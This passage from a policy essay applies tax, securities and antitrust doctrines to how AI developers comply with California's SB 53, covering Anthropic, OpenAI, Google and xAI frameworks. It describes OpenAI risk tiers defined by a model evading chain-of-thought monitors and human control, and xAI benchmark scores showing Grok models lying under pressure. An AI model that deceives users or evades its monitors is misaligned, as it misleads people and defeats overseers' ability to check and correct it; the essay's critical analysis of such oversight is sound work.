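The two approaches would differ most on a new kind of scheme. A court following the Tenth Circuit can ask what Congress wanted, while one following *Patel* needs a comparable case. Eid thought the closest case to Project Soy was *Cottage Savings*, which the taxpayer won.

Cottage Savings was an Ohio savings and loan association whose mortgages had lost value as interest rates rose. In 1980 it wanted to claim the loss for tax purposes without reporting it to its banking regulator. It exchanged interests in 252 of its mortgages for interests in 305 mortgages held by other associations. The regulator's accounting rules treated the two groups as substantially identical, so there was no loss to report. The tax authorities argued that this meant nothing had really changed. In 1991 the Supreme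 Court sided with Cottage Savings. The new mortgages had different borrowers and were secured by different houses, so the association had exchanged one set of legal rights for another, and its loss was genuine. It did not matter that the association had made the exchange only to save tax. The exchange could be a real change under the tax rule even though the banking rule treated it as no change, because the rules had different purposes.

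*Summa Holdings*, a 2017 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, goes further. Congress had created the DISC, a special company that exporters can use to reduce their tax and that need not do any business. It had also created the Roth IRA, a retirement account that grows tax-free but accepts only small yearly contributions. A family had its sons' Roth accounts acquire an interest in a DISC, and its export business then paid the DISC about $5 million over seven years, most of which ended up in the accounts. The tax authorities wanted to treat the payments as dividends to the business's shareholders, followed by excessive contributions to the accounts. The court refused because Congress had designed both devices as form without substance, even if it had allowed one to own the other by oversight. The majority in *Liberty Global* distinguished the case because Congress had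 expressly authorised DISCs to act without substance, but had authorised nothing similar in its 2017 tax legislation.

The case for respecting form is partly that it makes the law predictable and partly that it leaves lawmaking to Congress. Congress sometimes rewards conduct that would make no economic sense without the reward, as with some clean-energy credits, and sometimes offers a formal choice because it is simple to administer. A court that required a reason beyond the tax benefit would take away the reward or the choice. Eid's view is that correcting a drafting mistake is Congress's job.

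SB 53 contains duties of both kinds. A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text, and if it publishes on the thirtieth day, its motive for waiting is irrelevant. The duty to summarise its risk assessments is different, because an assessment is a real activity, and a document called a risk assessment does not prove that anyone did one. So even on Eid's stricter view, a court could check whether a developer did the work recorded in its paperwork for some of the duties that matter most. The Tax Court's method would be less useful, since a law in its first year has no comparable body of precedents.

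The Tenth Circuit's method requires a purpose to measure compliance against. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policy later. A developer that used its freedom to design its own safeguards but withheld the evidence behind them would gain a benefit the legislature did not intend.

### Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy

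Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. The company said its existing safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. It also praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified.

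Sixty-seven days later, Anthropic replaced the voluntary policy with version 3.0 and dropped its most famous commitment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

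The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the first group, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' dangers and its reasons for proceeding. It also promises to keep a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Some of its older promises, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, now appear only among its recommendations for the industry.

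Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security standard alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. To its credit, it withdrew the promise openly instead of complying in name only.

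Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, had mixed views in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They disliked the change at first, chiefly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to others, and they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would get the same attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. Anthropic would also still largely assess its own work, since only narrow conditions trigger outside review.

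They became more positive as they studied the policy. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and the Risk Reports cover some models it uses only internally. They had always thought a pause unlikely and preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover a competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause,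 and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that Anthropic's staff had never presented the policy as depending on what other companies did. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated more clearly that it could pause whenever it thought fit, as any company can.

Reading Anthropic's two documents as one arrangement would make only a limited difference to the pause. SB 53 lets a developer drop a commitment if it publishes the new text and a justification, and Anthropic published both on the same day. Even if the voluntary policy had counted as its legal framework, the state could have enforced the old promise only from January 1 to February 24.

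The promises that remain in the policy would be affected far more. If Anthropic missed a Risk Report, it would break the law as well as its own promise. Reading the policy together with Anthropic's compliance framework would also help the company in one respect. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 omits nuclear and radiological risks and drops an earlier reference to cyber operations, without explaining why. The compliance framework covers all of these, so someone who read only the voluntary policy would underestimate what the company has undertaken.

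The step-transaction tests give little support for treating the December and February decisions as one. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it was bound in December to make the February change. The compliance framework did not depend on the new policy, because SB 53 required a framework either way. The end result test comes closest. Karnofsky, who would lead the rewriting of the policy, wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, so he already wanted to loosen the policy when Anthropic chose to give legal force to the framework instead. That would justify a request for internal records. But he began pushing before SB 53 became law, and the reasons he and the company gave concern competitors, not liability in California.

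Treating voluntary promises as binding because a legal document accompanies them also has a drawback. A company that expected this would stop making such promises, and the public would lose both the Risk Reports and the power to enforce them.

The successive versions of the voluntary policy also deserve to be read together. Each revision of the escape clause could look modest compared with the version before it, but between 2023 and 2026 Anthropic went from a promise with an exception for emergencies to no promise at all. Tax law would probably not treat these revisions as a single transaction, because nobody seems to have planned the outcome in 2023 and each version worked without the next. But the public loses the same protection whether or not anyone planned it. Anyone judging a revised framework should therefore compare it with the original as well as with the version it replaced.

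### OpenAI's two frameworks and the missing tiers

OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each category except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says that this older document includes practices beyond what the law requires.

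In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI published no tier for any of these models in any category. It did publish ratings under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said in response that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks.

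OpenAI's wording is looser than the accusation suggests. OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it does not promise to name a tier. It would therefore breach its commitment if it published no assessment, but perhaps not if the assessment only lacked a tier label.

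If the two frameworks count as one arrangement, much of the gap closes, so looking to substance helps the company here. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and the published summary of that threshold is very close to the description of Tier 3 for cyber offence. The biological and chemical tiers also follow the older framework. Tier 2 uses the same novice and the same comparison with 2021 tools as the High threshold. A reader can translate one scale into the other for these risks, and insisting on the word "tier" would be formalism, but there is no tier to assign for harmful manipulation.

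Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection even when monitors read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control. The Preparedness Framework's category for AI self-improvement partly overlaps with loss of control, but the framework has no rating for evasion that a reader could translate into these tiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That is mainly evidence about misuse by people, and a comparison with an older model cannot place Astra in a tier.

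OpenAI could reply that it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But it also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made that estimate for Astra, its own promise required it to publish details. A joint reading cannot supply unpublished details, just as a tax court will not invent a step that nobody took. This is the most serious part of the Midas Project's allegation, and OpenAI's general statement of confidence does not address it.

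The case for treating OpenAI's two documents as one is stronger than it is for Anthropic's. OpenAI writes that the frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the new one refers readers to an appendix of the old one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. At all three releases, the ratings OpenAI published came from the Preparedness Framework alone. Under the mutual interdependence test, these facts are considerable evidence that the new framework does not work without the old one.

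Joining them would also disadvantage OpenAI. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project relied on a specific safeguard that the Preparedness Framework lists for models with High cyber capability. The new framework ties no particular safeguard to any tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk. It says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. If the new framework alone binds OpenAI, the clause at issue in February no longer has legal force.

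OpenAI gives an innocent reason for the division. The Preparedness Framework uses its own definitions of catastrophic risk, covers models regardless of their computing power and is meant to change as the science changes, none of which suits a legal document. No public evidence shows that the company wrote the new framework to escape the old clause, although it published the framework three months after the accusation.

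Still, OpenAI will find it hard to rely on the connection only when it helps. If it defends the missing cyber and biological tiers by pointing to its Preparedness ratings, California's Attorney General can ask why the safeguards attached to those ratings should not count as well. OpenAI could answer that using a test result from one document does not bind it to every promise in that document. That answer is reasonable for the ratings but weaker for the deployment rules, because the new framework refers to the old one for those rules.

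## Looking past labels

Many legal duties apply only to things in a certain category. A company must register the securities it sells and notify the authorities of large acquisitions. AI rules work the same way. SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one, but not with a minor update. A company that wants to avoid a duty therefore has a reason to call what it is doing something else.

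Courts often classify things by function, whatever their owners call them. They work out why the law singles out a category, which features make that reason apply, and whether the thing in question has those features. The best-known American test of this kind comes from a dispute over citrus trees.

### The Howey Company's groves

The W. J. Howey Company owned large citrus groves in Lake County, Florida. In the early 1940s it planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and sold the rest to the public in narrow strips. A sister company offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit, usually under a ten-year contract that the buyer could not cancel. On paper, each buyer bought some land and hired a manager.

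The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued to stop the sales. The Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who offers securities to the public to register them, unless an exemption applies, so that investors get full and fair disclosure. The Howey companies had registered nothing. The act counts an "investment contract" as a security but does not define the term. Two lower courts saw only an ordinary land sale and a separate management agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). It held that an investment contract is any scheme in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits solely from the efforts of the promoter or a third party.

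The first element, an investment of money, was easy to find. Buyers paid a set price per acre, and the company told the public it was selling the land to help finance further development.

The second element was a common enterprise. Of 42 buyers over about two years, 31 bought less than five acres, and their average plot was 1.33 acres. Plots that small would seldom have been worth farming alone. No fences separated them. The companies pooled all the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profits, and owners had no right to enter the land to market the crop without the service company's consent.

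The buyers also expected profits and did not want to live on the land or farm it. Most were business and professional people from outside Florida, and many were guests at the company's resort hotel beside the groves. The sellers told them that profits had reached 20% in the 1943–1944 season and that they could expect 10% a year over ten years.

The last element, that the profits come from the efforts of others, was the most debatable. The buyers had neither the skill nor the equipment to grow citrus, while the service company had 75 tractors and a contract that gave it full possession of the land. But buyers could hire another firm, and the service company's contracts covered only 85% of the acreage sold. The Court answered that the act regulates offers as well as sales, so it was enough that the companies had offered the land and the service contract together.

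Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He thought the case depended on whether the land and management contracts were really separate, a question two courts had already decided. Every buyer had inspected the property, and nine of the 51 had not signed a service contract. Other sellers might use such an arrangement to evade the act, he wrote, but that did not mean these sellers were evading it.

The majority's test does not require a scheme to escape the law, though Frankfurter was right that nobody had proved one. Investors in a distant business need the same information about it whether or not its managers meant to avoid registration. The Court also held that an honest mistake about the law would not excuse the companies.

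### Shares that were not securities

The same method can free someone from the legal consequences of a label. Co-op City was a non-profit housing development in New York with about 50,000 residents. To get an apartment, a family had to buy 18 shares of "stock" per room at $25 each, or $1,800 for four rooms. When construction costs rose, the average monthly charge per room went from an estimated $23.02 to $39.68. Fifty-seven residents sued under the securities laws, alleging that a 1965 brochure had falsely promised that the builder would absorb such increases. The defendants denied this and argued that the shares were not securities.

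The appeals court sided with the residents, partly because the statutory definition includes "any stock". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United Housing Foundation, Inc. v. Forman* (1975). People bought the shares to get a cheap home. The shares paid no dividends, could not rise in value, and could not be used as collateral. Each apartment had one vote however many shares came with it, and a family that moved out had to offer its shares back at the original price.

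The residents also argued that they did profit, through tax deductions, low rents and income from the development's shops. Justice Lewis Powell answered that any homeowner with a mortgage gets the deduction, that the low rents came from state subsidies, and that the brochure had never mentioned the shop income, which might not exist. The SEC had supported the residents, but its position contradicted guidance it had published two years earlier, so the Court gave its view no special weight.

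Looking to substance does not always favour the people a law protects. The residents lost their federal securities claim without any ruling on whether the brochure had misled them.

Powell added that a name is not wholly irrelevant, because a familiar one such as "stock" may lead a buyer to assume, with good reason, that the securities laws apply. A developer that publishes something called a "safety evaluation" likewise invites readers to assume that it tested the model they are using. But a developer that gives a small update a new version number for marketing reasons should not have to run a full round of tests just because the number changed.

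### What crypto assets did to the test

The results of a flexible test can be hard to predict, as happened with crypto assets (digital tokens recorded on a shared ledger). In 2017 the SEC concluded that an organisation called The DAO had sold its tokens as investment contracts. For years afterwards, the SEC applied the *Howey* test to crypto assets mostly by suing companies, which critics called "regulation by enforcement".

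Courts then reached conflicting results. In November 2022 a federal judge in New Hampshire held that the token of the company LBRY was a security, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC Gets Big Win From New York District Court Judge* (2024). In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres in Manhattan ruled separately on different kinds of sales of XRP, the token of Ripple Labs. According to Fortune (2023), she found that Ripple's sales of about $728 million of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts were securities transactions. She found that Ripple's sales on public exchanges were not, reasoning in a passage quoted in Blockworks' *Judge rules in SEC case vs Ripple* that the exchange buyers, like anyone buying second-hand, did not know whom they were paying.

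Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, rejected this approach eighteen days later. His ruling let the SEC's case against another token company, Terraform Labs, go ahead, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC v. Terraform Labs Pte. Ltd* (2023). BNN Bloomberg's *Ripple Ruling on Crypto Rejected by Federal Judge in Terra Case* reported that he declined to distinguish between coins "based on their manner of sale". That December he held that several of Terraform's tokens were securities. Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in 2025, so no appeals court settled the question in the Ripple case.

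Both judges were applying *Howey*, but the citrus grove buyers in that 1946 case had dealt directly with the sellers, so the Supreme Court had no reason to decide whether a buyer must know whose business the money goes to.

The SEC then changed its position. In January 2025 it set up a task force to clarify how securities law applies to crypto assets. In March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates commodity futures, issued an interpretation, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). It divides tokens into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. It names sixteen tokens, including XRP, as digital commodities, which are not themselves securities. A footnote adds the token of LBRY, which had shut down in 2023.

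The footnote does not strictly contradict the 2022 ruling, because in the SEC's view something that isn't a security can still be sold as part of an investment contract, as the Howey Company's land was. The SEC also acknowledges in the interpretation that *Howey* remains binding. Still, a company that had to decide in 2022 whether to register its token could hardly have predicted the agency's position in 2026, even though the test had not changed.

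The interpretation did not end the uncertainty. Davis Polk considers the main open question to be how long a token remains subject to an investment contract. In August 2026 the SEC proposed rules that would make some of the boundaries clearer for issuers. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes two exemptions from registration, one for offerings of up to $5 million over four years and another for offerings of up to $75 million. An issuer could also certify that its investment contract had ended because it had finished, or permanently stopped, the managerial work it had promised. The SEC could challenge that certification, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026), so an issuer could not end its duties just by declaring them over.

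### Economic effect in antitrust

Antitrust law went through a similar change. Sylvania, a small television maker, let each of its retailers sell only from approved locations. Continental T.V., a San Francisco retailer, wanted to sell in Sacramento too, and argued in court that the restriction was illegal. Under a 1967 precedent called *Schwinn*, this depended on who owned the televisions, even though shoppers might see no difference. A manufacturer that had sold its goods to a retailer automatically broke the law if it limited where the retailer could resell them. If it kept ownership and used the retailer as its agent, a court would first ask whether the restriction harmed competition.

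In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Supreme Court overruled *Schwinn*. Powell, again writing for the majority, held that courts should condemn a practice automatically only on the basis of its demonstrable economic effect, not "formalistic line drawing". Sylvania's restriction reduced competition among its own retailers, but it might also have helped the company compete with much larger manufacturers.

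In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the defendant relied on a formal argument. Kodak had stopped selling parts for its photocopiers to independent repair firms. It argued that because it faced strong competition in selling copiers, it could not, as a matter of law, have monopoly power over parts and repairs. The Court refused to end the case on that theory, holding that courts had to look at how the market actually worked. Owners who had already bought an expensive machine could not easily switch, and many could not have estimated its lifetime repair costs beforehand.

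### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Merger law can't rely on a full economic inquiry every time, because companies need to know before they close a deal whether they must report it. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to large acquisitions notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait while officials review the deal. If the parties use a transaction or other device for the purpose of avoiding the duty to file, 16 CFR 801.90 requires the authorities to disregard it and apply the act to the substance of the deal.

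In the rule's own example, two large companies want to form a joint venture big enough to require a filing. Instead of forming it directly, one of them sets up a subsidiary with assets of $3,000 and sells half of its shares to the other for $1,500. Both then put tens of millions of dollars into the subsidiary. Each step is exempt, but the companies must still file because they set up the subsidiary to avoid filing. The subsidiary serves much the same purpose as Mrs Gregory's Averill Corporation.

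Several AI deals have raised a harder version of this problem. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and press reports put the total payment at about $650 million. Inflection remained a separate company, so in form Microsoft had only hired staff and licensed technology.

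The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at what the deal had transferred. Under British law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. In September 2024 the authority found that the team, its know-how and the licence together counted as an enterprise, so it could review the deal. But it cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter.

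The American filing rules fit such deals less well. They cover acquisitions of shares, similar ownership interests and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, and neither does hiring someone. The authorities would have to rely on rule 801.90, which, unlike the *Howey* test, depends on the parties' purpose. A buyer could answer that it wanted the engineers and had no use for the start-up's products, customers or debts. The authorities would then need internal documents showing that the parties had chosen the structure to avoid review.

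In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar arrangement with the start-up Groq, reportedly for about $20 billion. The next month the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to escape review. At that point the FTC had not brought a case under 801.90 over a deal of this kind. The authorities can challenge an acquisition that harms competition even if the companies had no duty to file, but they may not learn of it in time to stop it.

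These deals can also leave safety commitments with nobody to carry them out. A start-up that has published a safety framework is still bound by it after the deal, but the people who knew how to test its models may now work for the buyer.

### Google's Deep Think update

The label for the model itself may also be in dispute. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use more computing power on a hard problem before answering. On February 12, 2026, Google released a Deep Think update that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model for which Google had published safety evaluations, had scored 31.1%. The gain looked like the "material increase in performance" for which Google promises new evaluations.

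The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. As Gallagher reports, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and that the results had shown the update to be safe enough for release. One week after the update, Google brought out a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published a separate safety report for it. Gallagher concludes that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on this new model, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

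Comparing 31.1% with 84.6% exaggerates what the update changed, because the lower score is for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. Google reported 45.1% for the first version of Deep Think in November 2025, and the increase from that to 84.6% is still large. Google's announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro also supports Gallagher's inference. In it, Google described the model as the improved intelligence behind the Deep Think update and reported that it scored 77.1% without Deep Think.

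Under a functional test, it would matter little whether Google had released a new model or a new mode of an old one. Developers evaluate a model to find out what people could do with it. If extra computing power lets an old model solve problems it used to fail, the old results may no longer show what people could do with it. Google could fairly reply that ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and that a higher score on them does not show greater skill at making weapons or attacking networks. But Google's framework refers to performance in general, and Google would need to run the evaluations to find out whether the improvement extends to dangerous tasks.

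Google's second answer is therefore much better than its first. If Google tested the updated system properly before release, it may have served the purpose of the evaluations clause, whatever it called the system. The public could not check this, because Google's reply to the Midas Project did not include the tests or their results.

The comparison with *Howey* fails here. The parties in that case agreed on most of the facts, so the Court only had to classify them. Outsiders did not know which model was answering users' questions on February 12, so a functional test would have been of little use to them. SB 53 also does not define "substantially modified". If a regulator decided the meaning case by case, developers could be as unsure of their duties as the sellers of crypto tokens were.

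### Which labels to check

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, offer a way to search for such labels. They study "avoision" under the EU AI Act, a term for hollow compliance that makes economic sense for the company. They sort it by how the company reduces its duties:

- It can place its product outside the law's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the definition. An AI company might have a person pass on a system's recommendations and argue that the system is no longer autonomous, even if that person almost always accepts them.
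- It can claim an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for research and some that are open source, so a company might describe commercial work as research, or release a model as "open" without what others need to use it.
- It can accept that the law applies but choose a category with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a "light truck", which faced looser environmental rules. A company selling AI to schools might present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, because the act is stricter about systems made for that field.

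Yew and colleagues mostly predict what companies might do, since few had needed to respond to the act when they wrote. Their categories show where to look, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done these things. The labels can also be accurate, as when a university releases a model so that others can study it.

Applied to safety frameworks and SB 53, the taxonomy suggests these checks:

| Label | What it might remove | What to find out |
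|---|---|---|
| "Not a frontier model" | Every duty under SB 53 | How much computing power went into the model, including later training |
| "Research preview" | Safeguards required for deployment | How many outsiders can use the model, and for what |
| "Internal use only" | Safeguards required for deployment | What the model can reach inside the company, and who checks its work |
| "Update" or "mode" | New evaluations and a new report | What users can do now that the tested version could not |
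| "Coding model" | Limits written for general models, as xAI argued about its honesty threshold | Whether the risk behind the limit is smaller when the model writes code |
| "Separate company" | Duties that depend on the developer's size | Who controls the company and its models |

SB 53 already applies regardless of some of these labels. Later fine-tuning counts towards its computing threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by counting only the first training run. The act also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A "preview" open to paying customers for ordinary work would therefore probably count as a deployment, while one limited to outside safety testers would not.

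## Testing effect and purpose

Even when a developer names its models and tests accurately, its safety commitment may have changed nothing. Tax courts face the same problem when a taxpayer borrows money to buy an investment and ends up where he started except for a smaller tax bill. Under the economic substance doctrine, courts examine what the transaction changed and why the taxpayer entered into it.

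### The test in section 7701(o)

Under section 7701(o) of the tax code, as quoted in Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025), a transaction has economic substance only if, federal income tax aside, it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and the taxpayer had a "substantial purpose" for entering into it.

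Before Congress wrote the doctrine into the code in 2010, some courts demanded both requirements, some accepted either, and others weighed them together. Where either was enough, a promoter could add a small but real bet on the price of oil to a tax scheme, and the buyer could argue that its position had changed because it might win or lose money on the bet. The code requires both, so the buyer must now also explain why it wanted the bet. A sincere purpose is not enough on its own either. A shop owner may sincerely want an insurance policy to protect her business, but if its terms ensure that it will never pay out, her position has not changed. Forvis Mazars' *Economic Substance Doctrine After Codification* notes that the tax authorities no longer accept arguments from older cases that required only one of the two.

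Taxpayers often defend a transaction by pointing to the profit they expected from it. Under section 7701(o), that profit counts only if it is substantial compared with the tax benefit. The court deducts fees and other transaction costs from the profit, then compares the two at present value, which is what future sums are worth today.

Suppose a company pays $10 million for an investment and a $150,000 fee to the promoter who designed it. In a year, it will get back $10.71 million and save $2.1 million in tax by reporting a $10 million loss that exists only on paper (the corporate tax rate is 21%). At an interest rate of 5%, the $10.71 million is worth $10.2 million today and the tax saving is worth $2 million. After subtracting the investment and the fee, the expected profit is $50,000, or 2.5% of the tax benefit, which a court would be unlikely to call substantial.

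Congress didn't specify what percentage of the tax benefit the profit must reach, so other cases are harder. Without the promoter's fee, the profit would be $200,000, or 10% of the tax benefit. If the paper loss were only $500,000, the tax saving would be worth $100,000 today, and the company could reasonably argue that a $50,000 profit was substantial. A company that fails this comparison can still win, but it has to show some other change in its position and some other reason for the deal.

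### A loan that failed and a lease that survived

The Supreme Court decided the two best-known cases on these questions long before 2010. In December 1953 Karl Knetsch, who was 60, bought about $4 million of annuity bonds from the Sam Houston Life Insurance Company. He paid $4,000 and borrowed the rest from the same insurer, which could recover the loan only from the bonds. The bonds grew by 2.5% a year, but he paid 3.5% interest on the loan, so he was bound to lose money before tax. Each year he paid the interest in advance, then borrowed back nearly all of the bonds' growth.

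Over two years Knetsch paid the insurer $294,570, received $203,000 back as further loans and deducted $290,570 of interest. He was $91,570 out of pocket, but the top rate of income tax was then above 90%, so the deductions could save him far more. Under their terms, the bonds would pay him $90,171 a month from the age of 90, but he kept borrowing against them and left only enough value to pay about $43 a month.

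In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), the Court disallowed Knetsch's deductions. Following *Gregory*, it set aside his motive, looked at what he had done, and found nothing of substance in the arrangement beyond the tax deduction. Three justices dissented because they thought Congress should decide whether to close the gap.

*Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978) also involved circular payments, but the taxpayer won. Worthen Bank wanted a new headquarters, but banking rules prevented it from financing and owning the building as planned. The Frank Lyon Company, an appliance distributor, bought the building for $7.64 million and leased it back to the bank. Lyon put in $500,000 of its own money and borrowed the rest from an insurer. For the first 25 years, the bank's rent exactly covered Lyon's loan payments. The bank could buy the building back by taking over the debt and repaying Lyon's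 $500,000 with 6% interest.

The government argued that Lyon had merely lent the bank $500,000 and could not claim an owner's deductions. The Court disagreed. Regulators had given the parties a non-tax reason for the lease, and the lender was independent of them. Lyon had also taken on a risk, because it was liable for the mortgage if the bank stopped paying rent. Justice John Paul Stevens, one of two dissenters, thought that the bank's right to buy at a fixed price left Lyon with little that distinguishes an owner from a lender.

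Lyon wanted a tax benefit and got one, but a judge who ignored the benefit would still find a bank that needed a building, a rule that stopped the bank from owning one, and a company with a large debt. A judge who ignored the tax benefit in Knetsch's case would find a man paying 3.5% interest to earn 2.5%.

### Removing the commitment

Someone judging an AI developer's promise can apply the effect requirement by comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the promise, if everything else, including its competitors, its customers and the law, were the same. They can also measure how much time, computing power and staff the company used, and what sales it lost, to keep the promise. They have to leave out the credit the company gets for promising, such as public goodwill, patience from regulators or a framework that satisfies SB 53, just as a tax court leaves out the tax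 saving.

A promise to encrypt a model's weights would often do badly on this test, because a company that fears theft by its rivals would encrypt them anyway. The encryption may be an excellent safeguard even though the promise didn't cause it. A promise to give outside testers 30 days with every model before release would do better if the company would otherwise have released its models as soon as they were ready. The company then loses a month of sales on each model, and outsiders can check the dates.

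Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise, so the best evidence comes from occasions when keeping the promise conflicted with the company's interests.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's honesty rule met several such occasions within three months. xAI (2025) set the limit in its Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025. To deploy a system, it required a "dishonesty rate" of less than one in two on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. For each question, the tester puts the model in a situation that encourages it to lie and records the answer, then asks separately what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model states a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

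These are the scores that xAI published:

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 7, 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |
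| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | 1.9%, with different grading |

When xAI set the limit, its main model, Grok 4, already met it with a score of 43%.

The coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, did not. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) compares the 71.9% with Grok 4's score but does not mention the limit. It says the result raised no serious concerns because xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Earlier, however, it acknowledges that people could use the model for general chat, and gives this as the reason for running the test. Gallagher adds that a tendency to deceive may matter more in a coding agent, which can act on a computer, than in a chatbot.

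xAI had a better defence in its own framework, though it did not use it in the model card. Under a section on deployment decisions, it called it "conceivable" that the benefits of a particular type of release would outweigh the risks found by one benchmark. But its example was a release to "certain trusted parties", while the coding model was free to the users of several popular programming tools. If xAI can use this exception for any product that it considers beneficial, the limit will never decide anything.

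The next case is worse for xAI because Grok 4 Fast was not a specialised coding model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. The framework does not mention modes, so xAI could argue that the limit applies only to a model's main mode. But xAI offered both modes to developers and recommended the reasoning mode for uses that especially need truthful answers.

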